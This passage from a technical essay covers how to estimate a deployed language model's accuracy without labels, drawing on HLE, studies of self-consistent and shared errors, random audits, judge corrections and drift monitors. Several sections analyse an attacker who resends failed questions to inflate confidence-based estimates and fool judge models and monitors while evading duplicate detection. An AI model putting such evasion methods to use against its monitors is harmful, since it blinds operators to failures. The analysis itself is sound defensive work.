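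HLE was released in January 2025, so its questions could not have been filtered using the 2026 models. Those models' remaining errors therefore show how much of the difficulty carries over to new systems. That difficulty is also declining. In September 2026, HLE's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. By October, the highest score Scale Labs listed for it was 60.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 80.2%. At that accuracy, AC can overestimate accuracy by at most about 20 points. The makers also keep a version of HLE up to date and have replaced some of its easier questions with harder ones, which partly restores the selection effect.

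*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence would have zero calibration error, even though it made up every answer. This is a fair criticism of HLE as a test of honesty, but it doesn't count against calibration error as a guide to AC, because AC for that model would be 0%, which matches its accuracy.

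### Questions with wrong answer keys

Some of the confident errors recorded on HLE are correct answers marked wrong because the official answer is wrong. These questions pass a filter that keeps the questions models fail, so filtering raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose that 3% of 70,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and that models "fail" all of these. If 13,000 questions pass the filter, the 2,100 bad ones make up 16% of them. Human reviewers would then face about five times the rate of wrong keys in the original submissions.

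In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 (sometimes only in the written explanation) and classed 689 as uncertain. They then compared models on the original and revised versions of the text questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, revised |
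|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 45 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 73 | 63 |

*All figures in percent.*

Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points and calibration error fell by 7 to 10. The models' average confidence over the whole set hardly changed, so AC would have estimated nearly the same accuracy for both versions. About 8 to 12 points of AC's apparent error on the original questions therefore came from how the answers were marked.

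The change was much larger on questions whose wording or official answer Zhai and colleagues had revised. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. After the revisions, every model in the comparison did better on these questions than on the full set, as one would expect if many of the questions had seemed hard only because their official answers were wrong.

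These figures may overstate the correction somewhat. The experts made the final decisions, but they could see answers from several models, which could have biased some of the new answer keys towards what models tend to answer. Even on the revised questions, calibration errors remained between 32% and 63%, so faulty answer keys explain less than half of the gap.

### Confidence and accuracy in the newest models

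In a November 2026 test reported in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a frontier model stated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average confidence (AC) was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine of them, or 10.3%, so AC would have overestimated its accuracy by 51 points. Open conjectures are also a selected set, though they are problems that people, rather than models, have failed to solve.

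The model's confidence still ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. It gave nine of them a probability of 0.80 or more, and it happened to resolve nine. ATC with a threshold of 0.80 would therefore have estimated its accuracy exactly, but only three of the nine conjectures above the threshold were successes. The other six were failures, which cancelled the six successes below it. An operator would have needed labelled results on similar conjectures to choose that threshold. A threshold fitted on ordinary mathematics questions would probably have been far too low, because the model gave every conjecture a probability of at least 0.5.

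*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on questions they had to research. The models routinely stated 90 to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely. Because GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence varied so little, its AC would stay above 90% for almost any set of questions.

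Training can make a model's confidence more accurate, but the improvement may not carry over to adversarial questions. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other subjects, it tracked how concentrated a model's answers were on one option. A model that reliably picks the same wrong option would therefore state high confidence, and filtering for questions that models get wrong collects this kind of failure.

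### What is known about the estimators on these sets

The papers on GRACE, HLE and HLE-Verified report calibration, but none reports tests of ATC, the difference of confidences (DoC) or an agreement-based estimate. No one appears to have published such a test on these sets or on TruthfulQA. The closest evidence comes from Guillory and colleagues, who tested AC and DoC on the ImageNet-A photographs and found that both greatly overstated accuracy.

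GRACE includes something similar to a test of ATC. Sung and colleagues used a confidence threshold fitted on ordinary quiz questions to decide when a model should interrupt. On the adversarial questions, models interrupted too often with wrong answers and too rarely with right ones. These two errors could partly cancel in ATC's estimate, but the models were wrong on most of the clues, so many more wrong answers could cross the threshold than right answers could fall below it.

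DoC would probably do little to correct the accuracy estimates for the early HLE results. Suppose GPT-4o had been 90% accurate on an ordinary exam with an average confidence of 95%. DoC would subtract 5 points from its AC on HLE, giving an estimate between 77% and 87% when the true accuracy was 2.7%.

Agreement between models might be a better guide to accuracy on HLE than confidence is. About three quarters of its questions require a written answer, so two models that are both wrong can easily give different answers. On the multiple-choice questions, there are fewer wrong answers to choose from, so wrong models are more likely to agree by chance. Whether agreement would help depends on how often models give the same wrong answer.

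### Are these sets too unusual to matter?

An operator could object that these question sets don't resemble real traffic. Customers don't ask about hummingbird tendons, and a model's score on questions chosen for their difficulty is weak evidence of its accuracy on the thousands of ordinary ones it answers each day. The selection example supports this objection, because even a perfectly calibrated model appears badly calibrated when tested only on questions it got wrong. A large calibration error on such a set therefore doesn't prove that AC would be wrong on normal traffic.

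Tests made of easy questions support it too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 simple questions that it would be surprising for a frontier model to get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly in a single try. Even if they were certain of every answer, average confidence (AC) would overestimate their accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

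An attacker can find failures by asking many ordinary questions, noting which ones the model gets wrong, and sending those again. If such questions made up a tenth of the traffic and had the 0.66 average confidence of the earlier example, AC would overestimate accuracy by 6.6 points. A check for unnatural inputs would find nothing, because the attacker doesn't need to alter the wording.

Honest users can also skew a set of questions toward failures, because someone who gets a bad answer is more likely to ask again than someone who gets a good one. Take the calibrated model that answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and suppose that half of the 250 users with wrong answers repeat their question and get the same answer. Now 750 of 1,125 answers are right, so accuracy has fallen from 75% to 66.7%, while AC has fallen only to 74%.

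Failures can also cluster by topic. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image. An operator whose customers mostly send pictures would see more failures than the overall score suggests.

The objection is therefore convincing about the size of the effect, but the problem remains. An operator can estimate the effect on ordinary traffic by multiplying the gap on an adversarial set by the share of traffic that resembles it. For the top model on HLE, the gap is between 15 and 39 points. If 5% of an assistant's questions in a day were that difficult, they would add between 0.8 and 2 points to AC's error for the day. For a slice containing only such questions, the error would be the full 15 to 39 points. The hard part is measuring the share, because when a model's stated confidence is 94% on almost everything, it can't be used to identify these questions.

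## Wrong answers that repeat across samples and across models

When a model gives about the same confidence for every answer, an operator can ignore the confidence score and ask the question again. If the model is guessing, its answer will often change. But some wrong answers appear in every sample, and some appear across models built by different companies.

Suppose a museum opened in 1911 and an operator asks a model ten times for the year. If the model answers 1908 three times and seven other years once each, its self-consistency is 0.3, a good reason to doubt the answer. If it answers 1908 all ten times, its self-consistency is 1.0, as high as if it had answered 1911 every time, and ninety more samples would only return 1908 again.

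Repeated errors do little harm to the accuracy estimate if their number stays steady, because the operator can measure that number on labelled data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 labelled questions correctly in every sample, makes repeated errors on ten, and makes scattered errors, as above, on the other ten. Average confidence (AC) is 93%, so the difference of confidences (DoC) method subtracts 13 points from AC on new data. When accuracy later falls to 70%, the DoC estimate falls to 73% if the ten new errors scatter, but stays at 80% if they repeat.

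### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives every time they sample it, even if the wording changes. They took the model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more with moderate randomness, and used a second model to check that all 16 meant the same thing. With more randomness, some of these errors would presumably not have repeated every time.

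One study counted self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. It tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. For example, if a small model makes 100 self-consistent and 300 inconsistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 and 50, the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to two thirds.

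Those models date from 2024, but a small test by Ding found something similar in newer ones. On 88% of 48 graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

Tan and colleagues then tested four families of error detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first used token probabilities, and the second asked the model whether its own answer was true. The third, semantic entropy, grouped sampled answers by meaning and measured how widely they spread across the groups. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. Each detector had to separate right answers from inconsistent errors, and then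 from an equal number of self-consistent errors.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

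*Ranges over four models and two question sets; 0.5 is guessing.*

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on inconsistent errors and usually the worst on self-consistent ones. It did worse partly because the test selects errors whose samples all agree, and semantic entropy measures that agreement. The other methods' drops are more informative. Even a probe that reads the model's internal activity found self-consistent errors harder to tell from right answers than inconsistent ones.

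The last row shows Tan and colleagues' proposed remedy. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, a probe on its internal activity produces another error score, and a weighted average combines the two scores. Larger second models helped most. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, with a probe trained on the same question set, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. The method needs labelled answers for training and access to both models' internals. Tan and colleagues measured how well the method ranks single answers, which doesn't show how accurate an estimate built on it would be.

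### Why the same error comes back

Models can repeat the same errors across different prompts as well as across samples. In Ding's main study, 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and ran overlapping sets of questions. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked on 28% of the science questions, and for at least one participant on 50%. On average, only 2.5 participants tried each question under a given condition, so being wrong for every participant is a weaker test than it sounds. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions.

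Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to see how much of the agreement came from a stable preference for particular wrong answers. For each question, they estimated that preference from the other participants' runs, simulated independent samples from it, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement. For example, if real samples agreed 80% of the time on average when the majority was wrong, and simulated samples agreed 72% of the time, the preference would explain 90% of the agreement.

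It explained 81 to 93% of the agreement on the multiple-choice science questions and 59 to 78% on competition mathematics, where an answer can be any integer from 0 to 999. For five newer open models, it explained nearly all of the agreement on both sets. Zhang and colleagues sampled those models under a different procedure, which may explain the gap between them and GPT-4.1. Either way, much of the agreement on a wrong answer comes from a tendency towards that answer, which will remain when someone asks again.

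### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A repeated error may mean that a model has learned something false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examine a different case, in which a model is confidently wrong even though it demonstrably has the correct information.

The researchers tested whether a model knew an answer by asking each question six times in a plain format, once for the model's most likely answer and five times with some randomness. A model passed a question if all six answers matched the reference. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B passed about two thirds of the trivia questions and about a third of Natural Questions. The researchers then put the questions each model had passed into a different prompt.

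The prompts were mostly harmless. In the February study, one came from a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students who only needed to pass a test and included deliberate typing errors, which put mild pressure on the model to be careless. The October study added personas, instructions to be truthful, and 56 everyday prompts that human raters judged to be neutral. When told to stick to the facts, Mistral changed its correct answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Across the October prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4 to 6% of the trivia questions they knew and 7 to 14% of the Natural Questions they knew.

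Simhi and colleagues identified the confident errors among these using three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. The February study found 10% to 40%.

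These percentages are shares of the errors, so confident errors make up a smaller share of all answers. Multiplying the percentages by the error rates under the everyday prompts suggests that a model is confidently wrong on between 0.3% and 5% of the questions it knows. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) would count these answers as right, but on ordinary traffic the right answers below its threshold, which it counts as wrong, can cancel them out.

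Confident errors were also more likely than other errors to recur when the prompt changed. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of confident errors from two different everyday prompts overlapped by 26 to 41%, compared with 5 to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Models tuned to follow instructions were more certain of their errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned version's had a certainty of at least 0.9. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

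### What an ensemble needs in order to be accurate

Even when one model repeats the same wrong answer, several models might still disagree. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, prove that an estimate based on such disagreement is accurate under stated conditions. Their method trains an ensemble of classifiers to check the operator's model and flags every input where too few classifiers agree with the model. It then gives the flagged inputs new labels that differ from the model's answers, trains another ensemble on them, and repeats. The accuracy estimate is the share of inputs that remain unflagged.

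The proof requires three things of the ensemble. Its members must rarely be wrong where the model is right, and they must keep disagreeing with the model on inputs already flagged. On the model's remaining errors, they must either be confidently right or disagree with one another. In symbols, let $\nu$ be the ensemble's error rate where the model is right, $\gamma$ its rate of agreement with the model on flagged inputs, and $\sigma^2$ the chance that two members disagree on those remaining errors that the ensemble doesn't confidently get right. If the model's true error rate is $e$, the estimate is off by at most

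$$\max\left\{\frac{\nu}{1-\tau}(1-e),\ \epsilon\, e\right\}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\frac{\gamma}{\tau}\left(1+\frac{\nu}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}\right)}{\frac{\sigma^2}{4}-\delta+\frac{\gamma}{\tau}} .$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of members that must agree with the model for an input not to be flagged. The method needs up to $1/\delta$ rounds, and the theorem requires $\delta$ to be less than $\sigma^2/4$. The theorem also requires $\tau$ to approach 1 as $\sigma^2$ shrinks.

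The limit on the estimate's error depends heavily on $\sigma^2$. Suppose the model is wrong 20% of the time, with $\nu = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.02$. If two members disagree on 80% of the remaining errors, one can choose $\tau = 0.71$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and the estimate is off by at most 3.6 points. If they disagree on only 10%, one can choose $\tau = 0.965$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and the limit rises to about 25 points. That is more than the model's error rate, so the guarantee isn't useful. If they never disagree on these errors, the theorem doesn't apply.

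Shared errors break the third condition. Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 inputs wrong. The ensemble is right on 60 of these, its members disagree with one another on 80, and it repeats the model's mistake on the other 60. The method flags only the first 140, so it estimates 86% accuracy when the true accuracy is 80%. Later rounds may catch some of the 60 shared errors, but only if retraining changes the members' answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a checker that makes the same mistakes as the model leads to an overestimate.

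They argue that ensembles of deep networks readily meet the conditions, and they report the best results of any method on 59 tasks with ordinary shifts. The theorem makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it would hold for crafted inputs too if the conditions did. But the third condition concerns inputs the model gets wrong, so an operator can't check it without labels. In the image experiments by Ledda and colleagues, an attacker with full access to five separately trained networks removed almost all of the variation between them.

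### How often different models give the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies share far more wrong answers than chance would produce. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both missed, using multiple-choice exams from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

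Ding made the same comparison between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, on a very small scale. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports much less overlap under a stricter definition. It took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one error in every sample and counted how often Llama-3.1-70B also made that error consistently.

| Models | Questions counted | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
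| Pairs among 71 models, HELM | Both wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Pairs among 349 models, Hugging Face | Both wrong | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Both wrong (15 questions) | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Both wrong (14 questions) | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Both wrong (12 questions) | 50% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen wrong in every sample | 9.6% | – |

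The last figure is low partly because it includes questions that Llama, a much larger model, answered correctly. Those questions were also not restricted to a few options, so two models that were both wrong could give different answers more easily.

Kim and colleagues also tested something very close to an agreement-based estimate. They used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the others against it. The error of such an estimate is

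$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, key wrong}).$$

Suppose the model and the key are both right on 67% of questions and both wrong on 12%, and the model alone is right on 3%. The model's accuracy is then 70%. If their answers match on a third of the questions both get wrong, the estimate is 71%. If they match on 60% of those questions, it is 74.2%. On the real leaderboards, each key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones, even though nobody had selected the questions to cause this.

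More recent studies also find that models share errors, and some suggest which models to combine. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured shared errors among 38 models on ten benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. Their score is 0 when two models match no more often than chance predicts, and its maximum is 1. They also measured how much the models' ordinary writing differed, using how well a compression program could shrink two texts together. The shared-error score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the texts had almost no effect on the score.

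*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. Leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as judges within Google's Gemini family. The average was only 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one. A weaker model of a different kind may therefore be a better check than a second leading model, although the most independent panels didn't always have the most accurate majority vote.

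Adding more models doesn't necessarily correct repeated wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers to a medical exam question agreed 55 to 59% of the time, and 13 to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the models to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous votes. Showing them retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14 to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous votes and 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones.

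Other evidence, however, suggests that models don't often agree on a wrong answer. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) gave 34 models 169 radiology questions and found that agreement usually tracked correctness, with four exceptions in which a large majority was wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) asked four models from different companies the same questions. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0 to 4% of mathematics questions, 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a broad exam with up to ten options each. The panel got only 37% of the science questions right, which is surprisingly low for these models, so I would give the mathematics results more weight.

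Liu also derives a formula for this rate. Let $a$ be the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $s$ the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer. For $M$ models,

$$P(\text{all give the same wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1 .$$

If four models are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors and $s = 0.6$, all four are wrong on 3.3% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.4%. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on only 0.16%. The formula describes naturally occurring questions, so it doesn't bound these rates when someone chooses the questions.

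### What repeated errors offer an attacker

None of these studies tested an attacker, so what follows is inference. An attacker who resends questions that a model has failed could keep only those that get the same wrong answer every time. Simhi and colleagues' results under neutral prompts suggest that such questions can be ordinary. If these questions made up a tenth of the traffic and every sample gave the same wrong answer, AC based on self-consistency would be 10 points too high, compared with 6.6 points in the earlier example, where questions were chosen only because the model had failed them.

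To find these errors, an attacker has to know the correct answers, because a repeated error looks exactly like a repeated right answer from outside. On the rough figures above, 1,000 questions that a small model knows the answers to would yield between 3 and 50 confident errors, though harder questions should yield more. If a system receives 8,000 questions a day, an attacker with 40 such questions would have to send each one 20 times to make up a tenth of the traffic, and an operator can spot duplicates without any labels. Varying the text around each question would hide the duplicates but lose some of the errors, because even confident errors often failed to recur under another prompt.

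A second model makes the attack harder only if the attacker chooses questions without considering it. If the second model repeated the first one's error on 9.6% of those questions, as in the comparison of Qwen and Llama, and they made up a tenth of the traffic, they would raise an agreement-based estimate by only about one point. An attacker who could also test the second model, or a similar public one, could keep only the questions that fool both, and the estimate's error would return to 10 points. Even with Liu's panel of four, a shared-error rate of 3% means that about 30 of every 1,000 science questions would fool all four models.

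## Checks that do not rely on the model's confidence

An operator can test an accuracy estimate by picking some of the day's answers at random and paying someone to look up the right answers and mark the model's against them. The marks don't depend on how confident the model was or how many other models agreed with it, so this check works even if the attacker has fooled every model involved.

### A random audit

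Take the main example again, in which an attacker makes a tenth of 8,000 answers wrong. True accuracy is 72%, average confidence (AC) gives 81.7% and average thresholded confidence (ATC) gives 82%. The operator draws 200 answers at random, and the marker finds 144 right. The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.72 \pm 0.062,$$

or 65.8% to 78.2%, which excludes both estimates. Few samples will contain exactly 144 right answers, but an audit of this size would rule out AC's figure about 88% of the time. With 400 labels, it would do so about 99% of the time.

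The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so 200 labels are as informative about eight million answers as about 8,000. It also assumes nothing about the inputs. About 20 of the 200 sampled answers will be to the attacker's questions, however ordinary those questions look.

The usual interval is an approximation that treats the sampled share as if it followed a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is guaranteed for every sample size and every true accuracy:

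$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 200}} = 0.096 .$$

The interval is now 62.4% to 81.6%, which only just excludes AC's estimate. A small part of the extra width comes from allowing for the largest possible spread, which occurs at an accuracy of 50%. That change alone would raise the margin from 6.2 to 6.9 points. The rest comes from not relying on the bell curve. With 200 labels the bell-curve approximation is good, so the wider margin matters mainly for very small audits or when an operator needs a strict guarantee.

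Both intervals require a random sample and correct labels. Reviewing only complaints or low-confidence answers would leave out the errors an attacker wants to hide. The operator should draw the sample after the questions arrive, so that nobody can predict which ones a person will check. Wrong labels cause a bias that more labels won't remove. If markers pass a tenth of the wrong answers, the audit's estimate will approach 74.8% as labels are added. If they check answers against a help article that the attacker has edited, they will pass every answer that repeats the false figure.

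A random sample of the whole day's traffic also contains few questions on any one topic. A topic with 200 questions would contribute about five of the 200 labels. In the earlier example, 80 crafted inputs on such a topic cut its accuracy to 48%, while AC was 86.8%. Thirty labels from that topic alone would give a margin of error of about 18 points, small enough to show that AC was too high.

### Labelling confident answers separately

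An operator can find confident errors with fewer labels by sampling confident answers as a separate group. Suppose that half of the 7,200 ordinary answers have 95% confidence and half have 65%, and that the model is calibrated on them. The attacker adds 800 wrong answers with 97% confidence. The 4,400 high-confidence answers now have an average confidence of 95.4%, but only 77.7% of them are right.

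Labeling 40 inputs from this group would reveal about 9 errors, while the confidences predict about 2. Labeling 40 from the whole day's traffic would reveal about 11 errors, while AC predicts about 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors stand out more in the confident group because a calibrated model would make few there.

The operator should still label some of the other answers. If the attacker's answers had a confidence of 0.65, they would fall in the other group and lower its accuracy from 65% to 53%. Labels from both groups also give the overall accuracy when each group's accuracy is weighted by its share of the traffic: $0.55 \times 77.7\% + 0.45 \times 65\% = 72\%$.

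### What ten labels can do

Ten labels are too few to estimate accuracy, since the margin of error would be almost 30 points. They can still help to choose between models, as Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. They used two sets of questions designed to expose models that rely on matching words. In PAWS, the model must decide whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing. For example, one might describe a flight from Oslo to Rome and the other a flight from Rome to Oslo. In HANS, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

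The models had been trained on similar ordinary data, but some had also seen a few trap questions, which made them better at those questions. Choosing the model with higher accuracy on ten labelled examples picked the better of two models in 82 to 91% of comparisons. Choosing the one with higher average confidence on the same examples was right in only 9 to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 9% was on PAWS, where the more confident model was nearly always the worse one.

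Ten labels were much less useful for comparing different types of network, identifying the better model only 61% of the time. The models were also small by current standards. Still, the results are direct evidence that a handful of labels can be a better guide than confidence on adversarial questions.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A small audit becomes more precise if the operator also has a second language model, called a judge, mark every answer. The judge's own score is usually biased. If it passes a share $q_1$ of right answers and correctly fails a share $q_0$ of wrong ones, then at true accuracy $\theta$ it passes

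$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of all answers, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A judge that passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would report 79.6% when true accuracy is 72%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures this bias on the answers that a person has also marked, then subtracts it. In the audit of 200 answers, the judge would pass about 159 and the person 144, a difference of 7.6 points. Subtracting this from 79.6% gives 72%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that this estimate is unbiased for any number of labels and gives a formula for its variance. Here the margin is 5.3 points, compared with 6.2 from the 200 human labels alone. Getting the same margin without the judge would take about 275 human labels.

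*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Now suppose the judge also passes all 800 of the attacker's wrong answers. Its raw score rises to 85.6%, even higher than AC. Measured against the human labels, that score is 13.6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is still 72%, with a margin of 6.1 points. Fooling the judge removes nearly all its value but doesn't bias the corrected estimate. An even worse judge, such as one that marked answers by tossing a coin, would do harm by widening the margin to 9.4 points.

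A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of that harm by giving less weight to a judge that correlates poorly with the human labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate the remaining harm in *No Free Lunch*. With a useless judge, a version that splits the labels in half remains unbiased, but its variance is higher than that of human labels alone, by 11% with 20 labels and 1% with 200. The more common version uses the same labels to set the weight and to estimate accuracy, so its estimates are slightly biased and its intervals are too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, those intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

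The human labels must come from the traffic under attack. Suppose the operator corrects today's 85.6% using the judge's error rates from last month. Solving the equation above for $\theta$ then gives 82.9%, almost 11 points too high. Fiedler shows a similar failure without an attacker. On biology questions, a judge marked one model's answers much more accurately than another's, and reusing a correction across the two models produced a confident result that favoured the wrong model.

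Other methods rely more heavily on the unlabelled data. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, infer the missing labels from the scores of several classifiers. With 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, their estimates had about one-fifth the error of estimates made from the labels alone. The gain is much larger than in the PPI example, but it depends on the classifiers' scores reflecting the true classes. If an attack made all the classifiers confident in the same wrong class, the method would probably infer that class, and a few dozen labels might not correct it.

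### Monitoring for a fall in accuracy

Repeating an audit raises the chance of a false alarm. An operator who runs a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm should expect about 18 false alarms a year. In February 2026, Zhang, Cai and colleagues proposed a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*).

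The method first uses labelled data from normal conditions to calculate $U_0$, an upper limit on the model's normal error rate. At each later step, it applies the PPI correction to a few human labels and a larger number of machine labels. It averages the corrected error rates since monitoring began and calculates a lower limit, $L_t$, on the true average. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon,$$

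where $\epsilon$ is the increase in error that the operator will tolerate. If $U_0$ has a chance $\delta_S$ of being too low, and $L_t$ has a chance $\delta_T$ of ever being too high, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

This guarantee holds no matter how poor the machine labels are. It assumes that the human labels are correct and that, at each step, the labelled and unlabelled questions come from the same distribution, which random selection ensures. The operator must also use only past data to set the weight given to the machine labels.

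In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step had one human label and 15 unlabelled answers. From step 200 they added questions that a different model had answered wrongly, so this is one of the few monitoring tests on something close to an adversarial question set. The average error rate exceeded the tolerated level at step 280. Their method, which also used machine labels, raised an alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only the human labels raised one at step 530, so the method needed about 30 fewer human labels.

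The saving depended on the machine labeller:

| Machine labeller | Steps to alarm, fixed weight | Steps to alarm, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only human labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels had raised no alarm by the end of the test. The total allowance for false alarms was a fairly lenient 25%, and a smaller allowance would delay the alarms.

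Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack on the machine labeller. In theory, such an attack can't raise the false-alarm rate above the limit or bias the estimated error rate, but it can delay the alarm. When the machine labels have full weight, the error estimate for a single step can range from −1 to 2, so the method needs a wider safety margin than it would with human labels alone. An accurate labeller more than makes up for this by reducing the noise, but if an attack makes the labeller inaccurate, the alarm could come later than if the operator had ignored the machine labels. Adjusting the weight given to the machine labels limits this delay, but the adjustment uses the previous 60 steps, so it reacts slowly to a sudden attack.

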